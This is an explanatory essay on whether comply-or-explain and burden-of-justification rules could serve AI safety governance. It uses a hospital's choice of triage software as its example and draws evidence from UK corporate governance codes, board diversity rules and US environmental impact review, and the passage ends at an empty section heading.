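# Comply-or-explain and burden-of-justification rules as tools for AI safety governance

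## What it means to make someone justify a choice

Comply-or-explain and burden-of-justification rules are a middle course between leaving a choice free and forbidding it. Each rule sets a preferred default that anyone may follow without giving reasons, and requires those who choose an alternative to explain why. Regulators have used such rules for decades in company governance, environmental review and medicine, and governments have begun to apply them to artificial intelligence. How useful they are for AI safety depends on whether having to justify a choice changes what organisations do or only what they write.

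A hospital wants software to help with triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. One product has published test results from researchers with no stake in its sale. A rival costs less and does more, but hardly anyone outside the company that makes it has tested it. The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that puts an AI system to use, and the company that built the software is its developer. (A company that runs its own system is both.) Assurance is evidence, which others can check, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. The independently tested product is therefore the better-assured system, though it may not be the safer one. The rival could turn out to be better for patients, but the hospital has little evidence to judge this by at the time of purchase.

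Hospitals face choices of this sort all the time. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) used survey answers from 2,203 hospitals to estimate that 81% used AI in 2025, and that 70% used it to predict how inpatients would fare. The evidence behind the products is uneven. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) looked at 173 products on sale in Europe in March 2023 and found no peer-reviewed evidence for 34% of them. Only about 45% of the newer studies were independent of the vendor. For triage itself, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Mohamed, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found 14 studies that met its criteria. All used past records, and only five tested a model on data from outside the setting where it was developed.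 However, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Nursing Interventions for Chronic Illness Care* lists an earlier review with seven prospective studies of AI triage, five of them randomised.

Outside testing can contradict a developer's claims about a model. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the example of a sepsis-warning model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software. The model scored 0.63 in external validation, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, far below its advertised performance. Not all hospitals do their own checks. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 70.7% of hospitals with machine-learning models evaluated the accuracy of all or most of them in 2024, and 56.9% evaluated bias.

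### Four rules for one purchase

A regulator that wants hospitals to favour the better-assured product could still leave them free to choose. Only the vendor would then have to make a case, and it would make that case to the hospital.

Comply-or-explain lets the hospital depart from a stated standard without anyone's permission if it discloses the departure and gives reasons. Readers who find the reasons poor must act themselves, as shareholders do under the UK's corporate governance code. A burden of justification is stricter because the hospital may buy the less-assured product only if it shows good grounds, usually including why the alternatives are inadequate. Doubt counts against the hospital, so a weak case prevents the purchase, whereas under comply-or-explain the hospital could still buy the software.

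Both rules need a reviewer, meaning someone who reads the justification and can act on it, such as a shareholder, a court, a regulator, a certifier, a colleague or the public. A ban doesn't need one, and a hospital that wants the banned product has to persuade the lawmaker to change the law.

### How a duty to explain could change conduct

The most hopeful idea is that people who expect to explain their choices think harder before making them. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments, reports many desirable effects on individual decisions, but the effects depend heavily on timing and audience. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment. Some answered confidentially, while others expected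 to defend their opinions to a stranger whose politics they either knew or did not know. Participants wrote out their thoughts either before or after taking a position, and coders rated the complexity of those thoughts from 1 to 7.

People who wrote down their thoughts before taking a position averaged 2.05 for complexity if they expected to answer to a stranger whose views they didn't know, against 1.56 if they answered to nobody. The same expectation lowered complexity from 1.64 to 1.39 among people who had already taken a position, who put their effort into reasons why they had been right. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. He said the useful kind involves an audience that people respect but whose views they cannot predict, and no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

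Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, found something similar among judges in China. A biasing stimulus had significantly less effect on judges who had to write their reasons before deciding. A forced pause for deliberation worked about as well, so the time may matter as much as the writing. Delegating the writing reinforced bias. This is a problem for large organisations. If a hospital's purchasing manager picks the software and its compliance office writes the justification two months later, the hospital loses the benefit of writing reasons before deciding and risks reinforcing the manager's bias.

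The form of the explanation matters too. In *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, Chen and Libgober (2023) showed US adults a highway bill and randomly varied which party they said had proposed it. A label from the respondent's own party raised support by 29.7 percentage points. Asking people to explain their view in a few sentences left that gap almost unchanged, while guiding them through a structured cost-benefit calculation cut it to 18.8 points. Short written explanations did better against a different bias, people's indifference to how many jobs a scheme would create. The respondents were ordinary citizens, so the exact figures should not be applied to hospital boards. There is some evidence from professionals. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, reports an experiment in which accountability improved regulators' recall and stopped them from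 overweighting the latest information.

A duty to explain can also work through fear for reputation, without making anyone think more deeply. That fear pulls choosers towards whatever their audience already likes. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, participants who had time to think first gave more liberal opinions to a liberal listener and more conservative ones to a conservative. *Do the Right Thing*, a simulation with advertising agency staff, found that accountability can lead managers to stress information acceptable to the people they answer to over the most accurate information. If the public cares mainly about a hospital's waiting times, publicity may push the hospital towards the faster, less-assured product.

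Some reviewers can block a choice that is poorly justified. Under what lawyers call hard look review, American judges examine a government agency's explanation for a regulation and strike the regulation down if the explanation is inadequate. But judges are not scientists. As the legal scholar Martin Shapiro wrote, "Courts cannot take a hard look at materials they cannot understand." *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* (Stephenson, 2006) argues that an explanation can still inform judges who can tell only that it is long, detailed and polished. Such explanations take time and staff to produce, so an agency will produce one only if it expects large benefits from the policy. Provided the agency and the court tend to want the same things, that effort gives the court some reason to approve.

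This argument applies only partly to AI purchases. The hospital may value the less-assured system because it is cheap, and a safety regulator learns little about how the system would affect patients from the hospital's willingness to fight for a saving. The signal also depends on a polished justification being hard to produce, and anyone with a language model can now draft one easily.

Finally, someone may use the record later. If a patient deteriorates in the waiting room, an investigator or a claimant's lawyer will want to know what the hospital knew about the software on the day it signed the contract. *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (2025) describes a strict version of this in American administrative law, where an agency must have an adequate justification when it adopts a rule and cannot defend the rule with reasons it produces afterwards. The article opposes that doctrine, partly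 because it leads agencies to waste resources on impenetrable explanations. A safety case is a more demanding kind of record. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the idea has now reached frontier AI development.

### A simple model

The model below is a simplification made for this discussion, not a result from the literature. It assumes the deployer chooses whichever option benefits it most.

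Let *B* be the extra value to the deployer of the less-assured system over the default. For the hospital, *B* is the money saved plus the value of the extra capability. Explaining the departure costs *c*. The reviewer rejects the explanation with probability *q*. If that happens, the deployer loses *L*, which covers the forgone benefit and any delay, penalty or embarrassment. The expected cost of departing openly is therefore *c* + *qL*.

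The deployer has another way out. Scope exit means escaping the duty by classifying the case as one the rule does not cover. The hospital might describe its triage software as a scheduling aid. Arranging this costs *e*, and with probability *r* someone catches the deployer, which then loses *M*, again including the forgone benefit. The rule changes the choice only if both of these hold:

*B* < *c* + *qL*  and  *B* < *e* + *rM*

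If either condition fails, the hospital buys the less-assured product, openly or by relabelling it. Under free choice, every cost is zero. A ban amounts to setting *q* at 1, which prevents open departure but leaves *e* + *rM* unchanged, so a ban is just as vulnerable to relabelling. Under comply-or-explain, nobody can formally reject the explanation, so *q* is the chance that readers react badly and *L* is the damage they can do. Thinking harder about the choice can lower *B*, because a hospital that examines the less-assured system properly may decide it is worth less than the brochure suggested.

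Raising *c*, by requiring longer forms and more studies, burdens well-founded and ill-founded departures equally. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the reviewer rejects a well-founded departure and *q*₂ the chance that the reviewer rejects an ill-founded one. Their expected costs are *c* + *q*₁*L* and *c* + *q*₂*L*, so the difference between them is (*q*₂ − *q*₁)*L*, which does not depend on *c*. It depends only on how well the reviewer can tell good reasons from bad and on how much is at stake. A high *c* alone blocks any departure worth less than *c* to the deployer, however good it would be for patients. Once *c* + *qL* exceeds *e* + *rM*, raising *c* further cannot deter anyone whom the risk of relabelling does not already deter.

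Stephenson recounts how the US workplace safety agency tried to set exposure limits for 428 air contaminants in one rule. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw the rule out because the agency had not adequately explained the risk from each substance, though the court acknowledged that the agency lacked the resources to analyse all 428 in detail. The law professor Thomas McGarity thought the agency had acted lawfully and reasonably. If he was right, the burden of explanation stopped a sound measure.

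The burden of justification also affects how much people try to find out before choosing. In *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise*, Stephenson shows in a formal analysis that making action more burdensome leads an agency to invest more in expertise if it would otherwise have acted in ignorance, and less if it would otherwise have left things alone. By analogy, a hospital already set on the less-assured product would examine it more closely, while a hospital inclined towards the default would stop looking and might never learn that something better was available.

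### Box-ticking, and what studies measure

Box-ticking means formally meeting a duty without the thought or change that its drafters wanted. One form is scope exit. Another is boilerplate, an explanation so general that it would fit any organisation and any choice, such as "after careful consideration, the hospital judged this product best suited to its needs." Boilerplate is common where it takes little effort to write and reviewers seldom reject it.

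Reflexive compliance is following the default to avoid having to explain a departure, even when departing would have been better. There is a hint of it in a study of judges, *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, in which Katz and Zamir examined how giving reasons affects rulings. According to a Bar-Ilan University page on judicial decision making, judges who write justifications keep closer to formal legal norms and rely less on their sense of equity. This does not establish that the rulings got worse, since keeping to the law is often what a judge should do. It does suggest that having to write reasons makes the conventional answer more attractive.

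Drafting alone will not remove the problem. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that specific rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, can produce a box-ticking attitude, while broad principles cost more to enforce.

Studies of justification rules measure three different things, and treating one as a stand-in for another causes much confusion. Some measure compliance, such as whether a hospital filed a statement when the rule required one. Others grade the quality of explanations by whether they give specific reasons and address the alternatives. A smaller number measure changes in conduct or harm, such as a different purchase or fewer missed emergencies. A good explanation need not mean a better decision. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) found through experiments with serving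 Chinese judges that judges may use a range of legal techniques to rationalise a biased ruling.

The rule might lead a hospital to switch to the better-assured system without improving outcomes for its patients. Hospitals file an explanation only when they depart from the default, so someone who studies only the filed explanations will miss every purchase that the rule changed for the better, along with every case in which a hospital complied without thinking.

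## Company governance codes: follow the code or explain why not

Comply-or-explain began in company governance, where researchers have studied it for decades. Listed companies, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, choose whether to comply or explain. Shareholders, who own the company and can vote out its directors, review these choices.

The rule arose from a series of British company failures. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Access the report*, the wallpaper group Coloroll and the Polly Peck group collapsed suddenly after publishing accounts that looked healthy. In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Adrian Cadbury to examine how boards report and who holds them to account.

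The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) contained a short Code of Best Practice. The London Stock Exchange planned to require every listed company registered in the UK to state whether it followed the code and give reasons wherever it didn't, starting with financial years that ended after 30 June 1993. A company could ignore the advice on audit committees, for example, as long as it disclosed this and explained why. The statement was a condition of listing, and the exchange could publicly censure a company that failed to make it.

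The committee thought a statute would work less well than a voluntary code because it would set a minimum standard, and boards would be more likely to obey its letter than its spirit. A voluntary code could describe best practice, leave some room for unusual circumstances and rely on shareholders to press for wider adoption. The committee also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies didn't back the code.

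That makes the early record hard to interpret. A board that complied in 1994 may have done so because it feared its shareholders or a new law. It may also have changed nothing, because the code largely described what well-run companies already did. About two-thirds of the 250 largest listed companies had audit committees before the code recommended them.

The committee also didn't treat an explanation as quite equal to compliance. Smaller companies that couldn't yet follow parts of the code could give reasons instead, but the committee wanted them to aim for full compliance. The FRC, which now maintains the code, is much more welcoming towards departures, but many boards and investors seem to have kept the older attitude.

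The committee left most enforcement to investors and the press. Auditors were to check only the parts of the statement they could verify objectively. Some investors took up the job quickly. In April 1994 a circular to investment managers, *Cadbury Code* (1994), announced a review of the 500 largest companies' statements, with reports to members every two months.

### One provision, from boardroom to vote

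The current UK Corporate Governance Code has broad principles and specific provisions, and comply-or-explain applies to the provisions. Under Provision 9, the same person should not be both chair and chief executive (reproduced in Euronext, 2024). The chair leads the board, which supervises the chief executive, so anyone who holds both posts is in effect supervising themselves. The earlier Cadbury Committee took the milder position that the roles should "in principle" be separate, and that a company combining them needed a strong independent element on its board.

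Suppose a board wants its chief executive to become chair as well. It should consult the major shareholders first. The UK Listing Rules then require the company to disclose the departure from the code, as the lawyer Mike Flockhart explains in a note on the FRC's guidance. The annual report should identify the provision, the period of the departure and the reasons for it. Shareholders vote on the directors at the annual general meeting but not on the explanation, so a shareholder who finds it poor has to vote against a director instead.

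In 2024, Greg Fitzgerald was both chief executive and chair of the housebuilder Vistry. At the annual meeting on 16 May, 79.28% of votes supported his re-election, according to Vistry's *Update on AGM Voting* (2024). The code asks a company to respond publicly when at least 20% of votes go against the board's recommendation, and 20.72% did. Housing Today's *Greg Fitzgerald will serve as chief executive and chair* reported that the board promised an update within six months, in line with the code.

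In the update, the board acknowledged that some shareholders objected mainly to the combined role. Fitzgerald kept both jobs, but the board had appointed Rob Woodward as Senior Independent Director, giving investors and the other outside directors someone else to talk to. It had also arranged an external evaluation of the board, including the combined role. These safeguards resemble the independent element that the Cadbury Committee asked for in 1992.

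Almost two years after the vote, Vistry announced in *Executive Chair and CEO to retire* (2026) that Greg Fitzgerald would retire and the company would separate the two roles. He was to give up the chair in May 2026. Alliance News' *Vistry promotes Adam Daniels to CEO to succeed Greg Fitzgerald* (2026) named the new chief executive that April. Fitzgerald attributed his retirement to timing, after more than 45 years in the industry. Vistry had also had cost problems in one division and a 38% fall in its share price in 2024. Shareholder opposition may have hastened the change, but the announcement doesn't mention it. The rule clearly produced a public record of the departure from the code and some extra oversight while it lasted.

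### What companies write when they depart

According to the FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), a good explanation is easy to understand and covers the background, a convincing reason for the company's alternative, the risks and how to reduce them, and whether and when the company expects to comply.

The FRC's model example comes from Rolls-Royce, which appointed Irene Dorner to chair its remuneration committee after she had been a member for five months, although the code asks for twelve. The company gave the dates, explained that her predecessor had left to focus on other commitments, and listed the experience that qualified her, including six of the committee's meetings and two years running human resources for a workforce of 55,000. An investor could dispute that explanation because it gives specific facts. By contrast, another company justified departing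 from Provision 9 by saying that its chair "continues to lead the Board effectively," which almost any company could say about its chair.

By 2009, more than fifty countries had imitated the British code, including Germany, which adopted its own version in 2002. That year, in *Applying ‘Comply-or-Explain’*, Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts (2009) analysed the statements of 257 large listed companies, 129 in the UK and 128 in Germany. They found 708 departures from the codes and sorted the explanations by the type of reason given. Two of the researchers worked through the first passages independently and compared results until they agreed on the categories.

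About 52% of the UK companies followed every provision, against 14% of the German ones. Around a quarter of UK departures and nearly half of German ones had no proper justification. Some companies gave no reason, and others gave what the researchers call an empty one. CeWe Color, for example, said that it wished to maintain its existing practice. Reasons tied to the company's own situation, the kind the rule was designed for, covered about half of the UK departures and only a fifth of the German ones.

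German law required companies to disclose departures from the code but not to justify them, although the code itself recommended giving reasons. The German companies were also smaller on average, had been subject to their code for only a few years, and more often had one dominant shareholder who could question the board directly. A two-country comparison can't show how much the legal wording or any of these other factors contributed to the difference.

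More than half of the German companies declined to publish what each member of the management board earned. About 43% rejected a suitable deductible on directors' liability insurance, which is the part of any claim that directors would have to pay themselves. The healthcare company Fresenius argued that publishing individual pay would make it harder to reward individual performance. That may be right, but directors also lose privacy or money under these provisions, and they decide whether to follow them. A deployer that saves money by buying a less-assured AI system has the same conflict of interest when it writes its own justification.

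Some objections were useful even though they had nothing to do with a company's special circumstances. UK companies persistently refused to follow a provision that kept chairs off remuneration committees, and the code's drafters came to agree with them and changed it. If the provision had been legally binding, the companies would have had to obey a mistaken rule while lobbying to change it.

Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, went further into the quality of the writing. They took companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest on the London exchange, and compared explanations from 2004/5 and 2011/12. They assessed seven characteristics: where the explanation appeared, how complete it was, whether the company had copied it, its length, how hard it was to read, how specific it was, and whether the auditor had raised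 any concern. Their main results were:

| | 2004/5 | 2011/12 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies departing from at least one provision | 75% | 47% |
| Total departures | 537 | 253 |
| Average length of explanation | 74 words | 87 words |
| Explanations under 30 words | 14% | 12% |
| Provision identified and reason tailored to the company | under 40% | about 60% |
| Explanation not specific to the company | 55% | 60% |

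In the later period, companies departed from the code less often. When they did, they wrote longer explanations and more reliably identified the provision they had not followed, but the explanations were, if anything, slightly less specific. About a quarter of explanations were missing or inadequate in both periods. Nearly all were difficult or very difficult to read on a standard readability test.

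Shrives and Brennan ran 32 explanations for combining the roles of chair and chief executive through plagiarism software. Twelve partly matched those of other companies, but the shared wording came from the code, so companies seem to produce boilerplate without copying each other. No auditor raised a concern about any of the companies, but this is weak evidence of quality, because auditors had to check only whether companies disclosed departures from nine particular provisions.

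Shrives and Brennan worry that companies are moving towards compliance and away from good explanation. Their data fit that reading, but the companies with the clearest reasons for departing may have had temporary problems and fixed them, leaving companies that explain their departures less well. The study also excludes companies that claimed full compliance, and the FRC found several companies that had made that claim while departing from at least one provision.

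Other studies found similar results. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, followed 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and found rising compliance alongside frequent use of standard explanations. Galle (2014), in *‘Comply or explain’ in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK*, examined 237 annual accounts for 2005 to 2007 and found high compliance but inadequate explanations. The level and quality of compliance varied with company size and with how long the country had had the rule, so some of the weakness might be due to inexperience.

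In Britain, though, the quality of explanations is still inconsistent 34 years after the Cadbury Report. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) found that 39 of 100 sampled companies departed from at least one provision. Only some explained clearly why their approach suited them, what the risks were and whether the arrangement was temporary.

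### Whether companies changed what they did

Pensions are the clearest British example of a change in conduct. Under Provision 38 of the 2018 code, executives' pension contributions should be in line with those of the wider workforce, but many companies departed from this provision for years.

In the FRC's yearly samples of 100 companies, the number that disclosed any departure from the code fell from 73 in the 2022 review to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025 (*Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting*, 2025). The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) attributed the fall to 28 mainly to the pension provision, as companies moved away from contracts that didn't comply. By 2025 only three companies in the sample still disclosed a pension departure.

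These companies changed what they paid people, not just what they reported. The option to explain also let them wait for old contracts to expire, whereas a sudden legal ban would have needed transitional rules. But every listed company faced the same code at once, so there is no comparison group, and large investors were campaigning against generous executive pensions over the same period. The code gave those investors a standard to cite, and it is unknown how much the code or the campaign would have achieved without the other.

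The rise from 25 departures in 2025 to 39 in 2026 deserves some caution. If both samples were random, the 14-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The latest review also paid special attention to small companies, which depart slightly more often, and was the first under the 2024 version of the code. The FRC presents the rise as a sign that companies are using the code's flexibility. On its own account of the rule, it is right not to treat departures as failures, but the count alone isn't enough to tell whether the 39 had good reasons.

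A provision may influence companies before it takes effect. Provision 29, which applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later, strengthens boards' accountability for risk management and internal controls. Just over half of the companies sampled in the FRC's 2025 review mentioned it, and a year later 92 of 100 companies reported preparing for it. These figures rely on the companies' own descriptions, and nobody yet knows whether their controls will work better.

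*Board Reforms and Firm Value* (Fauver, Hung, Li and Taboada, 2017) has a stronger design. It covers reforms in 41 countries and compares changes in companies' market value in countries that had reformed their board rules with changes over the same period in countries that had not. Value rose after reforms, and it rose more where the reform used comply-or-explain than where it imposed binding rules. The gains came from reforms to the independence of boards and audit committees. Separating the chair from the chief executive made no clear difference, which weakens the case for Provision 9.

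This is the best evidence that comply-or-explain does something useful, but it doesn't come from an experiment, unlike the evidence on doctors who must justify prescriptions. Governments choose when to reform and which type of rule to use, and a country may choose comply-or-explain because its investors are already active enough to make it work. Market value also measures what shareholders gain, so a rule that protected patients or the public at shareholders' expense could lower market value even if it worked as intended.

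Rules about women on boards allow a more direct comparison with harder law, because directors are easy to count. From 2013 Dutch law set large companies a target of at least 30% women and 30% men on their boards. A company that missed the target had to explain why in its annual report but faced no further consequences. Most companies missed the target. Since January 2022 the supervisory boards of listed Dutch companies have had to be at least one-third women and one-third men. If a board falls short, appointing someone who doesn't improve the balance has no legal effect.

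Under the first Dutch rule, a company with a weak excuse could publish it and appoint whomever it liked. Under the second, the seat stays empty until the company finds a suitable candidate. In terms of the model described earlier, the second rule raised the penalty for rejection, *L*, from mild embarrassment to loss of the appointment, and the chance of rejection, *q*, to nearly 1.

Canada took an even lighter approach than the first Dutch rule. Since the end of 2014, regulators in most provinces have required listed companies to disclose how many women they have on the board and whether they have a policy or a target, and to explain why if they don't. The rule itself sets no target. In annual reviews by the Canadian Securities Administrators, women's share of board seats rose from 11% in 2015 to 27% in 2023, or about two percentage points a year. Some of this increase would probably have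 happened anyway, since investors were pressing for more women on boards in many countries. The reviews don't measure how much of it the rule caused, because they have no comparison group of similar companies without the rule.

The Dutch and Canadian cases suggest that companies can move steadily towards the default under disclosure rules when outside pressure already favours it, but that a government wanting a particular result by a particular date will need something stronger. Women's share of board seats is also unusually easy to verify. Deciding whether a hospital has bought the better-assured triage software takes judgement, so a quota for it would be hard to draft.

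### Shareholders as reviewers

Critics complain that shareholders don't read companies' explanations and that they punish any departure from the code. These complaints are consistent, because an investor who doesn't read the explanations can only judge a company by how many times it departs from the code.

In the earlier model, such an investor is as likely to reject a well-founded departure as an ill-founded one, so *q*₁ equals *q*₂ and the rule pushes companies towards the default whether or not they have good reasons to depart from it. This may do little harm if the default suits nearly every company, but if it suits only most of them, the rest adopt arrangements that are worse for them and report full compliance.

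The FRC (2026) accepts that reflexive compliance happens. It describes a culture in which companies, investors and their advisers regard departures from the code with suspicion, and it thinks this leads companies to declare full compliance even where an alternative would serve shareholders better. The FRC is in charge of the code and has little reason to invent such a problem, so its account is probably reliable. Nobody has a good figure for how common reflexive compliance is, because companies that comply don't have to give their reasons.

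It would also fit what Tetlock and colleagues found about people who know their audience's views. Boards know what their shareholders prefer. Proxy advisers, which recommend how shareholders should vote, publish their voting policies, so a board can look up in advance which departures from the code will attract a vote against it. The FRC has asked investors and advisers to make those policies more flexible and to consider the explanation before deciding.

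Share prices were supposed to help enforce the codes, because investors would mark down a company whose departures looked unjustified. Seidl and colleagues mention a 2002 McKinsey survey in which fund managers said they would pay an average premium of 14% for well-governed European and North American companies. This is weak evidence that fund managers read compliance statements. Yet many companies give no proper reason for their departures, and Seidl and colleagues infer that these companies either don't regard the market as an effective monitor or explain themselves to major shareholders in private.

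Private explanation may work well for an investor who owns 5% of the shares and can call the chief executive. It doesn't help small shareholders or the public, and it leaves no record for anyone to check later.

Defenders of the rule reply that flexibility is valuable even if companies seldom use it. Much of the evidence on departures supports them. In the UK sample studied by Seidl and colleagues, the most common explanation for departing from the code, at 24%, was a temporary problem specific to the company. For example, a director might leave early because of ill health, which would upset the balance between executives and outsiders on the board. In the FRC's 2025 review, nine companies departed from the provision on audit committees, mostly for a short time after board changes. A strict law would put such companies in breach immediately or force the regulator to write exemptions for many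 different circumstances.

Longer departures can make sense too. Arcot and Bruno (2007), in *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, found that British companies departing from the code for valid reasons performed better than those that complied fully. The departures may not have caused the better performance, because companies with capable boards may well both perform better and write better explanations. But the result is evidence against treating every departure as a warning sign, as voting policies based on counting departures roughly do.

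Defenders of comply-or-explain have a strong case with sudden vacancies and expiring contracts, where the reason is easy to state and the departure from the code is temporary. When a departure is lasting and benefits the people who chose it, someone has to be willing to weigh the reasons, and shareholders have done so inconsistently. At Vistry, just enough shareholders objected to require a response, and the board kept the arrangement.

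Shareholders are also unusually well placed to do this job. They own the company, they lose money if directors run it badly, and the largest employ people to read annual reports. Patients sorted by a hospital's triage software have none of these advantages. For comply-or-explain to work for AI deployers, someone other than the people affected will probably have to read the explanations.

### Making everyone explain

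An "apply and explain" code removes the attraction of silent compliance by requiring an explanation from everybody. Organisations must apply a set of broad principles, with no option to depart, and describe how they do so. The UK Listing Rules treat the principles of the Corporate Governance Code this way, but leave its provisions under comply-or-explain. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the Wates Principles for large private companies also use apply and explain. South Africa and Mauritius both adopted apply-and-explain codes in 2016.

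Under comply-or-explain, a company that follows the default writes almost nothing, which makes the default attractive for reasons unrelated to its merits. Under apply and explain, a company has to explain its arrangements whether or not it follows the default. It therefore gains nothing by pretending that the standard arrangement suits it, and companies with unusual but sensible arrangements no longer stand out.

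The drawback is that companies with little to report still write a great deal. In its 2025 review, the FRC looked at how companies applied the principle that directors should promote the desired culture. Most did not describe any specific action the directors had taken. The FRC gave "People are central to our success" as an example of an empty phrase.

The FRC has since tried to shift company reporting towards results. Its *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024 Key Changes* describes a new principle, in force since January 2025, that companies should focus their reporting on the board's decisions and their outcomes, and explain departures from the code clearly. In the first review under the new code, companies still too often described what the board had discussed and left out what changed afterwards. Reporting on AI may have the same weakness. Of the 100 companies, 95 mentioned AI and 68 considered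 it within their risk frameworks, but a company can do both without revealing which systems it uses or how they were tested.

Broad principles are also hard for reviewers to check. A board can claim to apply a principle about culture or effective leadership in almost any way it likes, and an outsider will struggle to show that it hasn't. By contrast, any shareholder can check compliance with Provision 9 by seeing whether the same person is chair and chief executive, though the rule may be crude and separating the two jobs may not make companies more valuable.

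## Environmental impact statements in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they plan to do or permit before they commit to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), it covers more than 100,000 federal actions a year and is among the most frequently litigated environmental statutes. Shareholders who dislike a company's explanation can vote against a director, but for most of the past half-century, a judge who found an agency's environmental analysis inadequate could stop the project. A law signed in December 2026 took away much of that power.

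### From proposal to lawsuit

An agency first decides how much review a proposal needs. Routine actions, such as minor building repairs, usually fall under a categorical exclusion, which covers types of action that normally have no significant environmental effect. For other proposals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*, the agency generally writes an environmental assessment if it expects no significant effect or doesn't know whether there will be one. This shorter study ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to prepare a full environmental impact statement, which is required for major actions likely to have significant effects.

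The Forest Service wrote a full statement in the 1980s when a developer wanted to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. A statement has to compare alternatives, including doing nothing. In this case they ranged from no development to a resort for 10,500 skiers at a time. The agency invited the public and other agencies to comment on a draft, and had to respond to the comments in the final version. The state's game department warned that the valley could lose more than half of its mule deer. The Forest Service then recorded its decision to permit a resort for 8,200 skiers, the second-largest option.

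When opponents of a project sue under NEPA, courts ask whether the agency acted arbitrarily, which mostly means whether it properly considered the issues it had to address. Judges don't ask whether they would have made the same decision, as Waters (2026) explains in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a suit by opponents of a ski resort, the Supreme Court held that NEPA prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." The court said the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even at the cost of the entire deer herd, if it had followed the procedure and decided that the skiing was worth it.

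NEPA has no default option in the strict sense, because no alternative is adopted automatically when the agency's reasons are poor. The government-wide regulations that applied from 1978 came closest to creating one by requiring an agency to name the environmentally preferable alternative when it recorded its decision. An agency that chose something else therefore had to do so openly.

In another respect NEPA was much stricter than the UK's corporate governance code. A court could cancel a project's approval, and the developer then had to wait while the agency repaired its analysis. An agency determined to approve a harmful project could usually do so in the end, but it couldn't be sure when. Congress hadn't spelled out this role for judges, who took it on in the early 1970s, starting with a case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland. They reviewed agencies' work under the Administrative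 Procedure Act.

### Whether agencies change their projects

The simplest hope for NEPA was that an agency would learn about a project's effects and choose a less harmful one. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?*, by the law professor Eric Biber, calls this hope perhaps naive. Congress passed the act partly because agencies seemed unsympathetic to the environment, and an unsympathetic agency could ignore the new information.

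Biber thinks the staff who produce the information may matter more. An agency of civil engineers that must study how its dams affect fish will need to hire fisheries scientists. They are likely to care more about fish than the engineers do, and they can raise objections while the engineers are still designing the dam.

Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the classic study of this, examined the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, which built many American dams. Taylor found that environmental specialists inside both agencies got projects changed despite having little formal authority. Their influence depended on people outside the agency. A specialist could warn a project manager that a weak analysis would give an environmental group grounds to sue, and the group relied on the specialist's work for information about the project.

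Taylor's account explains how a purely procedural law could affect what agencies build, but it covers only two agencies during NEPA's early years. Congress was passing other environmental laws at the time and public concern was high, so both agencies might have changed somewhat anyway. Taylor's account also implies that the specialists would lose influence if outsiders could no longer cause trouble.

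*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger and more recent set of 108 impact statements, spanning 22 years, and found that public comments led to substantive changes in the decision in 62% of them. Agencies modified the alternatives in 78 cases and credited comments in 69 of those. They modified their plans for mitigation (measures to reduce the harm) in 45 cases and credited comments in all of them.

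Agencies changed their preferred alternative less often, and the abstract gives two different figures for this. It reports that comments led to an entirely new preferred alternative in 11% of cases, but also that agencies selected a new preferred alternative in 21 of 104 cases (about 20%) and always credited comments. The lower figure may exclude switches to an alternative already in the draft, but the abstract doesn't explain the difference. A cautious estimate is between a tenth and a fifth of cases.

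An agency's decision to credit a comment is weak evidence that the comment caused the change. The agency must respond to comments, and it looks better in court if it seems to have listened. It may have already planned the change, or made it because of a budget cut or a senator's objection, and then cited a comment that asked for the same thing. Agencies credited comments for all 45 changes to mitigation plans, which suggests that crediting comments is partly a convention. There is also no comparison group of similar projects without public comment. The conclusion that agencies often changed their projects during the review is therefore safer than the conclusion that public comments caused those changes.

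*How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?* used software to compare the text of draft and final statements. It found minimal changes and no substantive shift in emphasis, and concluded that public comments appear to have little effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict Stava and colleagues. If an agency moves a road 200 metres to spare a wetland, the final statement may devote as much space to water as the draft did, in which case an analysis of topics would miss the change.

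### Long documents and long delays

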